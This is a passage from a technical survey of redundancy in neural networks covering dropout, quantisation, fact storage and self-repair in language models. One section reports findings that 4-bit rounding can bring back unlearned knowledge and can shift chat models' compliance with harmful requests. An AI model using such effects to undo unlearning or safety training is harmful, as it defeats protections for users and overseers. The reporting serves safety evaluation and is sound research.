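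Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may explain these groups, since units with the same incoming and outgoing weights would end up in the same group. Groups can also form because different parts of a network handle different parts of a task. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of pictures to give the sum of the two class numbers, a task that lets a network process the pictures separately. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more clusterable than networks trained on pairs from a single class.

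### Individual units matter less

A network can spread a signal across units without making copies of it. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied AlexNet, an image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Ari Morcos and others had reported that a unit's selectivity for one class is a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this but also found that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels.

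Zhou and colleagues therefore recorded the largest loss that removing each unit caused in any class. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a loss of over 10 points. They then trained another network with 50% dropout on that layer. Both networks had dropout in two later layers, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding it to one more. With the added dropout, every unit's largest loss was much smaller, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower.

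Dropout also greatly reduced the number of units in the layer that matched a recognisable visual concept, such as a bed. Mixtures of features would have this effect, but exact copies would not, because a copy of a bed detector is also a bed detector. For example, if one unit responds to both beds and waterfalls, and another responds to beds but is suppressed by waterfalls, neither matches a single concept, although the pair can still tell the two apart. The theory allows both outcomes, since a linear network can have the same dropout penalty with separate features as with mixtures. The evidence from Lange and colleagues points to groups of near-copies, while the evidence from Zhou and colleagues points to mixtures.

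Individual units became more important in the layer just before the one with dropout, which Zhou and colleagues describe as compensation. This may happen because many units in the later layer now draw on the same earlier unit, so removing it would damage all of them together. Copies protect a signal only from losses that occur after the copying, so an experimenter who ablated only the later layer could overestimate how robust the network is.

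### Steeper spectra

Marshall and Kirchner varied dropout in a network that compresses and reconstructs CIFAR-10 images. Higher dropout generally made the eigenvalues of the activations fall off more steeply, although at a rate of 20% the power-law exponent was still close to −1. Higher dropout also enlarged the step in the later layers' spectra. This step was less sharp than a linear error-correcting code would produce, so they suggest that the network's code is partly nonlinear.

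They also projected the activations onto a few random directions and measured how much of the variation in the input these projections explained. The share increased with dropout and with depth. This fits the idea that information about the image is spread across so many units that even random combinations of them contain it.

However, dropout can also make a spectrum steeper by weakening minor features, without adding copies. In the earlier example of a linear network with two hidden units, the target strengths were 4 and 2, and 50% dropout reduced the best strengths to 2.5 and 0.5. If the incoming and outgoing weights are equally large, the variances in the hidden layer are proportional to these strengths, so the stronger feature has five times the variance of the weaker one instead of twice. The steeper spectra could therefore reflect more copies, fewer features or both.

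### Fewer features

Bereska and colleagues counted features directly. They trained networks on three versions of a parity task, in which the network must determine whether an odd or even number of four particular bits are on. The hidden layer had 16, 32, 64 or 128 units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0% to 90%. As dropout increased, the number of effective features F fell steadily, by up to 50%, and the fall was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones. Accuracy also fell, so the networks may never have learned some of the missing features.

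The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show how dropout can make a tightly packed code less attractive. Without dropout, two units can hold five rare features in a pentagon. Most of these features involve both units, so a feature remains intact only if neither unit drops out, which has probability (1 − p)². The alternative is to hold only four features, two on each unit with opposite signs. Each of these needs just one unit and survives with probability 1 − p. If a damaged feature counts as lost, the average number that survive is

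pentagon: 5(1 − p)²

opposite pairs: 4(1 − p)

The pentagon and the pairs do equally well at a dropout rate of 20%. At 10%, the pentagon is better, with 4.05 surviving features against 3.60. At 40%, the pairs are better, with 2.40 against 1.80.

This calculation ignores partial damage, but trained toy networks behave similarly. With 40% dropout, two-unit networks pack features no more tightly than opposite pairs, however rare the features are. A rate of 15% has an intermediate effect. Lower accuracy does not fully explain this, because a network without dropout still packs its features more tightly when training stops at the same error.

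Dropout reduces superposition when features are rare, but it can increase it slightly when features are common and differ in importance. In that case, the toy network trained without dropout stores only the most important features, at right angles to each other. With dropout, it also stores faint traces of less important features, which overlap slightly with the rest.

### Do copies crowd out features?

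Proca and colleagues found that dropout increases redundancy, but dropout also makes networks lose features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that both could happen if redundant copies take up space and push out the least useful features.

The linear theory allows a rough test of the idea. Suppose a network should transmit four features with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. The formula from the previous section gives the best strengths under dropout, and we can calculate F from them. The table assumes that the sparse autoencoder finds the true features and that the incoming and outgoing weights are equally large, which makes a feature's typical activation proportional to the square root of its strength.

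| Hidden units | F without dropout | F at 50% dropout | F at 80% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.88 | 2.90 | 1.95 |
| 16 | 3.88 | 3.78 | 2.90 |
| 64 | 3.88 | 3.86 | 3.78 |

With four units, the network loses the weakest feature at 50% dropout and the two weakest at 80%. With 64 units, it keeps all four at both rates. This matches the sharp fall in narrow layers and the small fall in wide layers that Bereska and colleagues observed. As they propose, narrow layers lose features because each feature needs several units to keep its dropout noise low, and a narrow layer does not have enough units for all of them.

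The evidence from trained networks is less complete. Proca and colleagues measured redundancy, and Bereska and colleagues counted features. Neither group did both, so neither checked whether the same network gains copies as it loses features.

The toy networks with two units are a counterexample to any general rule, because dropout reduces their features from five to four without creating copies. Each of the four features depends on a single unit, so losing either unit destroys two features. The network drops the fifth feature because the pentagon formed by five features is fragile, and it uses the freed space to keep the remaining features apart. A fall in F can therefore mean that a network has become less distributed, whereas a need for copies would make it more distributed.

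The results of Lange and colleagues neither support nor contradict the proposal. The number of clusters barely fell, whereas it might have fallen more if copies had displaced whole groups of features. But a layer with 64 units and at most about six clusters can lose many features without losing a cluster.

A better test would measure both quantities in the same networks while varying layer width at a fixed dropout rate. If copies crowd out features, F should recover as the layer widens, while redundancy stays high. If F stayed low in a wide layer with spare capacity, something else, such as poor learning, would have to explain the missing features.

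### Little effect in a wide layer

Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with dropout rates from 10% to 80%. The share of units they could discard was almost completely independent of the dropout rate, although they had expected stronger dropout to make random subsets of units more useful on their own. They conclude that this kind of redundancy may be inevitable in a sufficiently wide layer.

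The layer's width explains why the network did not lose many features. If 100 equally strong features share 2,048 units, the linear formula predicts that 50% dropout weakens each of them by only 5%, and 80% dropout by 16%. Width does not explain why redundancy failed to rise, because a wide layer has plenty of room for more copies.

The layer's redundancy may already have been close to the maximum on an easy task like CIFAR10, but it had ample room to increase on the flower task, which needed most of the units. The measure is also sensitive to training. When Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet50 on images altered to mislead it, a much smaller random subset of units was enough to match the full layer.

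A more promising explanation is that the measure depends on what a newly trained classifier can learn from the units, which dropout doesn't change much. Such a classifier can recover a feature from almost any large enough set of mixtures, and it can amplify units that contribute little to the network's own output. Dropout penalises uneven contributions to that output. Evening them out can make the original network more robust without changing what a new classifier could learn.

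The choice of tasks could also play a part. Dropout encourages redundancy in the features that help the network recognise ImageNet classes. Some details that distinguish one flower from another may contribute little to that task, so dropout would do little to make the network encode them redundantly.

This result is therefore consistent with the ablations by Zhou and colleagues, who kept the network's own later layers, but it conflicts with a broader claim that dropout increases redundancy by every measure. How much redundancy a study finds depends on whether the remaining units are read by the network's original later layers or by a new decoder that can learn to use them differently.

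### Dropout in language models

Most of these experiments used small networks or image classifiers, and developers of language models have gradually moved away from dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace this change in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Hinton and colleagues originally used a rate of 50%, while BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three influential language models from 2018 to 2020, used 10%. The developers of LLaMA, an open model released in 2023, did not report using any dropout.

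The main reason is that models usually see each passage only once during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. This gives them little opportunity to memorise the passage, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps in this setting by training BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, and the 160-million and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, which learns to predict the next word. They compared training without dropout to training with a dropout rate of 10% or 30%, depending on the model.

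Models trained without dropout did better on every measure. They predicted text more accurately and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering, but only marginally higher on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than using none. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 15% did less harm than 30%.

The result applies to training that uses each text once. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for two or three passes over much smaller datasets, they used 10% or 15% dropout, whether or not pretraining had used it. Their comparison does not show whether dropout would help a large model that repeats its pretraining data, which makes overfitting more likely. The largest model they tested is also small by current standards, though they expect the result to carry over to similar training of larger models.

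They also compared how easily they could change facts stored in BERT models trained with and without dropout. For each type of fact, such as where people were born, they shuffled the answers and edited the model to give the new ones. Then they tested it on new wordings of the same facts. MEND, an editing method that changes the model's weights, succeeded significantly more often on models trained without dropout. ReFT, which keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations in several layers while the model runs, worked equally well on both.

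Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so changing one copy leaves others in place. This could also explain why ReFT was unaffected. If the copies feed into the same running total, changing that total can override them all, wherever they are stored. But the comparison does not locate any copies. Models trained with dropout were also worse at predicting text, and a weaker model may be harder to edit for other reasons.

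Dropout at a low rate also doesn't guarantee a steep spectrum. Marshall and Kirchner found that the eigenvalues of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, fell off slowly in every layer, with exponents above −1. This is less visible redundancy than one might expect from a model trained with 10% dropout. They attribute the slow decay to the nonlinear nature of language. Separating the effect of dropout from the effects of the data and the architecture would require a comparison with a version of GPT-2 trained without dropout.

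## Limited numerical precision

Developers have largely stopped using dropout in language models, but they often round a trained model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding disturbs every weight, much as noise would, but it changes a given weight in the same way every time. A network trained with rounding can therefore adapt to it without storing anything twice.

### The grid and its error

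With b bits, a quantisation grid has 2ᵇ points, and *RefQSR* (2024) gives the usual formula for the distance between them. For a range from α to β, the step is

d = (β − α)/(2ᵇ − 1)

Clipping sets values outside the range to the nearest endpoint. For a range of −1 to 1, the step is 0.133 with 4 bits and 0.0078 with 8 bits.

Inside the range, the rounding error lies between −d/2 and d/2. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval, its variance is d²/12, an approximation that *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) credits to Widrow and others. Going from 4 to 8 bits divides the variance by 289. Narrowing the range also makes the steps smaller but clips more values.

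This error can't always be treated as independent noise, because units that are copies of each other all make the same error. If ten units all hold 0.3 and the grid has a step of 1, all ten round to 0, and averaging them recovers nothing. If the units instead add different offsets before rounding, from 0.05 and 0.15 up to 0.95, two of them round to 0 and eight round to 1, for an average of 0.8. Subtracting the average offset of 0.5 gives 0.3. Redundant units are therefore more useful against rounding when they differ from each other, like the neurons with different thresholds in the earlier example without noise.

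Amplifying a signal overcomes additive noise, but it helps against rounding error only if the range stays fixed. If the range expands to fit the largest value, multiplying every value by ten also multiplies the rounding step by ten. Floating-point formats have finer steps near zero, so their errors grow roughly in proportion to the value. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses fixed-size and proportional errors separately. As with noisy weights, proportional errors favour spreading a signal, as long as the errors are independent.

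### More precision or more units

A layer can store a number precisely in a few units or coarsely in many. For example, four binary units can store one of 16 equally likely levels, from 0 to 15, if they stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1. Fifteen binary units can also store it if each turns on when the level reaches a different threshold, so that the number of active units is the level.

A single flipped unit can shift the four-unit code by up to 8 levels, but shifts the threshold code by only 1. If each unit flips independently with probability q, the average squared error is (64 + 16 + 4 + 1)q = 85q for the four-unit code and 15q(1 − q) + 85q² for the threshold code. The table also includes two codes in which some of the binary units are copied and decoded by majority vote.

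| Code | Units | Largest shift from one flip | Squared error at 1% flips | Squared error at 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4 | 8 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Binary, three copies of the largest unit | 6 | 4 | 0.23 | 3.9 |
| Binary, three copies of every unit | 12 | 0 | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| One threshold per unit | 15 | 1 | 0.16 | 2.2 |

The unit that stands for 8 causes three quarters of the binary code's error, so copying only that unit removes most of the error. When flips are rare, taking a majority vote over three copies of each of the four binary units gives a smaller error than the threshold code, and it uses 12 units instead of 15. However, a linear readout cannot compute a majority vote. If it averages each set of three copies instead, the error at a 1% flip rate is 0.29, which is worse than the threshold code's.

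Each threshold unit carries little information that the others lack, although no two are copies. Losing one merges two neighbouring levels, which removes 0.125 of the 4 bits, while losing any unit of the plain binary code removes a whole bit. This redundancy reduces capacity, since 15 reliable binary units could distinguish 32,768 levels instead of 16.

### Rounding after training and during it

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished network, which can distort the existing code but cannot reorganise it. In quantisation-aware training, the network computes its outputs with rounded weights while training adjusts a more precise version of them. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, which would normally stall training. The usual remedy is to treat the slope as 1, as *2DQuant* (2024) does.

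A network can become more robust to rounding while becoming less redundant. Suppose two weights of 0.4 carry the same signal, for a total of 0.8, and weights must be rounded to whole numbers. Rounding after training turns both into 0, and the signal disappears. Rounding during training can lead the network to move one weight to 1 and leave the other at 0, for a total of 1. This preserves the signal but makes it depend on one weight instead of two.

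Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that training with P-bit weights acts like reducing the number of weights from N to

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ is a constant fitted to the results. Models trained at low precision also lost less when rounded further afterwards. They had less effective capacity but more tolerance, which is the trade that copies would produce, although the example with two weights shows that copies are not needed for it.

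### How densely models store facts

If a model's weights already hold as much information as they can, rounding them should destroy some of it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen birthdays, employers and other details, so they knew how many bits the facts contained. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter (a weight or other trained number) after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times.

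Rounding these models from 16 to 8 bits had a negligible effect, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit weight that holds 2 bits of knowledge uses a quarter of its storage, which Allen-Zhu and Li take as a sign of compact storage. They also found that removing the last of L layers can destroy much more than 1/L of the knowledge. The loss would be about 1/L if each layer held its own facts, and smaller if the layers held copies. A larger loss suggests that the layers hold synergistic information. These models were trained without dropout, so dropout put no pressure on them to store copies.

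If a network tolerates 8-bit rounding, this mostly shows that the last digits of each weight were unused, which is weak evidence of redundancy between weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about unused digits by a different method, which estimates capacity at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits increased the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

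Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need rounding during training. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested this with the same kind of biographies and included models whose weights could take only three values. With 25 million parameters, these models retained only 9% as much knowledge as a 16-bit model. Their perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was only 1.6 times as high, so it did not reflect most of the loss.

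The models first learned many of the facts, then lost most of them late in training, when the learning rate (the size of each update) passed through a harmful range. The loss was not a fixed limit of three-valued weights, since a shorter final decline in the learning rate increased capacity 2.7 times. Training on a third as many people also raised the retained share, to 49%. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to the output layer, where weights grew without limit around a detail the model could never predict. A low score after low-precision training can therefore result from unstable training, not only from a lack of capacity.

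Some kinds of information may also survive rounding better than others. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested whether 4-bit versions of the Pythia models could still exactly reproduce passages that the original models had memorised. "Predictive ability" here means the original perplexity divided by the perplexity after rounding.

| Model size | Memorised passages retained | Predictive ability retained |
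|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million parameters | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion parameters | 72% | 96% |

Sasi suggests that general ability is spread more redundantly than individual memories. But the scoring may explain part of the difference. A passage counts only if the model gets 32 tokens (words or parts of words) right in a row. If rounding gave each token an independent 1% chance of error, 28% of passages would fail, which matches the loss in the largest model. Giving credit for each correct token would make the comparison with perplexity fairer.

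### Does more training data make rounding worse?

Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a finished model does more harm if it has trained on more text. Beyond some point, extra training even makes the rounded model worse. They suggest that the model packs more information into its weights as it sees more data, so each disturbance does more damage. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same trend in more than 1,500 rounded versions of Pythia models. For a model with N parameters, D tokens of training text and P bits, the fitted increase in loss is

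0.017 · D^0.525/(N^0.226 · P^5.50)

According to this formula, ten times as much text multiplies the damage by 3.4, and ten times as many parameters divides it by 1.7. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by 4.9.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that these studies mixed up the effects of the amount of data and the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. The learning rate of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens, so the two effects could be separated. The damage from rounding rose early in training, stayed fairly level, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. In the paper's own experiments, models with 160 million parameters suffered similar damage after the learning rate fell, whether they had trained on 10 billion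 or 100 billion tokens.

The shape of the loss around the final weights offers an explanation. Near a minimum, an error eᵢ in weight i increases the loss by about ½hᵢeᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that weight. If rounding errors are independent and have variance d²/12, the average increase is

(d²/24) · Σhᵢ

This is similar to the sensitivity penalty for noisy inputs, but it applies to weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated Σhᵢ during training and found that it followed the same pattern as the damage from rounding. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima and less damage. Averaging the weights from several points in training had a similar benefit.

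A flat minimum doesn't imply redundancy. In the earlier example, the total curvature of the outgoing weights is the same for one strong unit as for several weak ones. Seeking flat minima has also brought only small gains so far. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), 4-bit rounding increased the perplexity of a small Pythia model by 10.2% with this approach, compared with 11.0% without it.

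When rounding is part of training, more training text still seems to increase the damage from rounding somewhat. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, ran 268 experiments, mostly with 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations or both. With both at 4 bits, ten times as much text increased the damage by 22% on average, far less than predicted by the formula for models rounded after training. Increasing model size from 74 million to 594 million parameters reduced the damage by 34%.

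### A few numbers that the model depends on

Large models also concentrate some of their activity in very few units, the opposite of a distributed code. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these very large activations occur in two of the model's internal dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change with the input, so they act as constants, which the model needs. They also make attention heads focus on the tokens where they occur.

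A few weights are just as critical. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that setting one weight to zero can increase perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. These "super weights" produce some of the very large activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the activations to a single input channel of one feed-forward layer, which triggers them when its value is extreme enough.

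Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed ruined all five models, and the perplexity of OLMo-1B rose by a factor of 3,663. In five other models, removing weights chosen for their large size had no measurable effect, so a large weight is not necessarily critical. The test does not show whether those five models have critical weights elsewhere.

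The damage from losing a critical weight or activation is a poor measure of how much information it holds. An activation that is the same for every input carries no information about the input, and a single 16-bit weight can store at most 16 bits. These numbers are critical because the rest of the network has come to depend on their particular values.

Outliers make quantisation hard because they widen the gaps between the grid's levels. Suppose that all activations lie between −1 and 1 except for one at 100. A 4-bit grid from −1 to 100 has a step of 6.7, so every ordinary activation rounds to −1. With 8 bits, the ordinary activations still share only six levels. Clipping the range at 1 would preserve them but turn the 100 into 1, and the model's output depends on that large value.

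Engineers can limit the damage by giving each small group of numbers its own grid, or by storing the parts that are hard to round more precisely. Chen and colleagues found that outliers in the inputs to one feed-forward layer were the main obstacle to 4-bit training, and kept those inputs at 8 bits. *Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) keeps a small set of influential weights at high precision and rounds the rest coarsely. In a model with super weights, most weights can tolerate coarse rounding, but a handful cannot. *Float8@2bits* (2026) exempts layers with super weights from coarse rounding in some model families but not in others.

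### How rounding can reverse unlearning

Unlearning is extra training that makes a model forget particular material, such as private or copyrighted text. It is meant to leave everything else intact, so it usually changes the weights only slightly. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that rounding the weights to 4 bits tends to bring back the supposedly forgotten knowledge. At 8 bits, the models behaved much as they did before rounding.

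Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.45. On a 4-bit grid from −1 to 1, both values round to 0.467, so rounding erases the change. On an 8-bit grid, they round to 0.420 and 0.451, so the change remains.

More generally, if a change c is smaller than the step d, and the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between grid points, the change alters the rounded weight with probability c/d. On the 4-bit grid, a change of 0.01 leaves about 92% of rounded weights the same and moves the other 8% or so by a full step, 13 times the intended change. On average, these larger moves make up for the missing ones, just as the different offsets did for the ten rounded units. A consistent change across a great many weights can therefore be preserved in their total, while a change that depends on precise adjustments to a few weights is likely to be lost or turn into noise.

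The evidence doesn't show that rounded models consistently refuse less, as they would if rounding undid safety training in the same way. One might expect that effect because safety training also comes late and can involve small changes.

### Refusal after quantisation

*Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which quantisation sometimes weakened models' refusal of harmful requests and sometimes strengthened it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, looked for the reason in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

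The models responded differently to the same 4-bit method. When a reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, Qwen2.5-3B went on to give harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% before rounding. Based on human labels, the estimated increase was larger, at 19 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with adversarially worded requests fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. However, it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

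To test whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise of equal size. The changes in behaviour went in both directions and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the estimated shift in both models, though neither reversal was significant by itself. Adding half of the error to Llama-3.2-3B reduced compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, which the independent-noise approximation leaves out.

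This is also why the number of bits doesn't reliably predict whether a format will cause a shift. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format, caused no significant shift in Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B, but another 4-bit format with the same storage per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya also cites an audit by Sahil Kadadekar in which no Q4_K_M version changed the refusal rate by more than 3 percentage points, while some other methods changed it by up to 57.

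Models preserved refusal best at 8 bits, where Kaya found no significant change in any model after correcting for the number of tests. Rounding to 8 bits still changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts when a compliant reply had already begun, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. An audit that looked at only a few of the changed answers could mistake them for a loss of safety.

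Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili, who found that the internal direction associated with refusal also stayed almost identical after 8-bit rounding and after AWQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounded weights. But the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often in Kaya's test, by 4.8 points, so preserving the direction may not be enough to keep behaviour unchanged.

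## Self-repair in language models, with and without dropout

Rounding changes every weight slightly, whereas ablation removes a whole component. Even so, ablating an important component of a language model often changes the output very little, because later components change what they add to the output. Researchers first described this effect, called self-repair, in a model trained with dropout, and suspected that dropout was the cause.

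### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the margin, the right name's logit minus the other name's, which averaged 3.56. A margin of that size makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John.

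They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this to steer three "name mover" heads away from John, so that these three copy Mary's name to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

To check whether they had missed anything, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is correct. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now adding Mary's name to the output, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the remaining two mainly copy John's.

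Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover again on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The increase was larger when they removed more name movers. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is about half the backups' gain, which suggests that other components adjusted in turn.

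Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which would have trained the model to cope with missing parts. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the output needs a contribution of x, and each unit is missing 10% of the time, while the others are not rescaled.

| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One unit contributes x | 0.10x² |
| Two units contribute x/2 each | 0.055x² |
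| One unit contributes x, and another replaces it when it is missing | 0.01x² |

A backup unit that responds when the main unit is missing does better than two units that share the work evenly, because the output is wrong only when both are missing. But dropout in transformers usually deletes scattered numbers from a block's output and leaves the rest of each head's output in place. GPT-2's training would therefore hardly ever have produced the kind of damage that Wang and colleagues caused.

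### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without any dropout. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

Their method compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. If a layer adds 5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1.5, changes in later layers have restored 3.5 of the 5, or 70%.

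McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternative prompts. After each ablation, they recorded how the direct effect of every later layer changed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

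After ablations in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. These changes were most predictable when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, with the ablation explaining 92% of their variation. The 92% is not the share of the lost logit that was restored.

Later attention layers produced only part of the response. They produced most of it after ablations in earlier layers. After ablations at layer 23, nearly all of it came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less.

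### Could dropout still make self-repair stronger?

The Chinchilla result shows that self-repair can occur without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the guess about GPT-2, but that claim is too strong, because a model without dropout cannot show where the backups in GPT-2 came from. Dropout might also strengthen an effect that would occur anyway.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families while the models processed ordinary text. They found self-repair in all of them, including LLaMA, whose developers did not report using dropout. This made it less likely that the Chinchilla result was an isolated case. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it more than made up for the ablation, so that removing a helpful head improved the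 prediction.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an informal account by Arthur Conmy, who worked on the GPT-2 study. In the comments on *a walkthrough of interpretability in the wild w authors*, Conmy described experiments on GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that reportedly had no dropout. Four heads in its sixth layer help to continue repeated sequences. Ablating three of them improved the model's predictions, but ablating the same three when the fourth was already missing made the predictions worse. Heads in the same layer cannot respond to each other, so Conmy suggested that the model uses the three heads' outputs differently when the fourth is missing. Conmy's impression was that models without dropout still compensate, "just to a lesser extent".

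This is weak evidence that dropout strengthens self-repair, because GPT-Neo differs from GPT-2 in other ways. For example, researchers can often read GPT-2's developing answer from its middle layers, but the same method fails on GPT-Neo.

A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in dropout and ablate comparable heads in both, but no one appears to have published one. The matched BERT and Pythia models from the editing experiment described earlier would be suitable, but that experiment did not measure how they respond to ablation.

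### Suppression that disappears with its target

Self-repair can happen without another component taking over the removed one's role. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though the component's direct effect was x. The 0.7x difference counts as self-repair.

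Callum McDougall and others showed that one of the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When earlier heads stop promoting that word, this head has less to suppress, which can help offset the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in individual neurons of the last feed-forward layer. In LLaMA-7B, they ablated a head two layers before the end and looked at the words for which it mattered most. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. These neurons often counteracted the head in the intact model and did so less after the ablation.

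The neurons that contributed most to self-repair varied from word to word. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers in more than 16% of cases. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, so the few strongest do not account for the whole response.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the sum of all its layers' outputs by a number S proportional to the sum's length. Ablating a component can shorten the sum, which makes S smaller and enlarges the remaining components' outputs.

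Suppose an experimenter ablates a head in the last layer and no other component responds. If S′ is the new divisor and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the old logit gives the formula in Rushing and Nanda's paper:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If the answer's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.21 rather than 0.5, because the 2% increase applies to the whole remaining logit. If S/S′ is above about 1.034, removing the head raises the logit.

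Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, on the words where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these words when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero.

They estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers and models. They call this a rough indication, partly because they had to limit each measurement to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. They also call the figure a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If 70% of a direct effect is restored, rescaling that offsets 30% of the direct effect accounts for 43% of the repair.

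### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the mechanisms on the indirect-object task. Let D be the direct contribution that an ablation removes and H the resulting fall in the margin. The repair is then

D − H = R + B + N

where R is the reduction in suppression by heads known to suppress the leading answer, B is the net change in all other remaining heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

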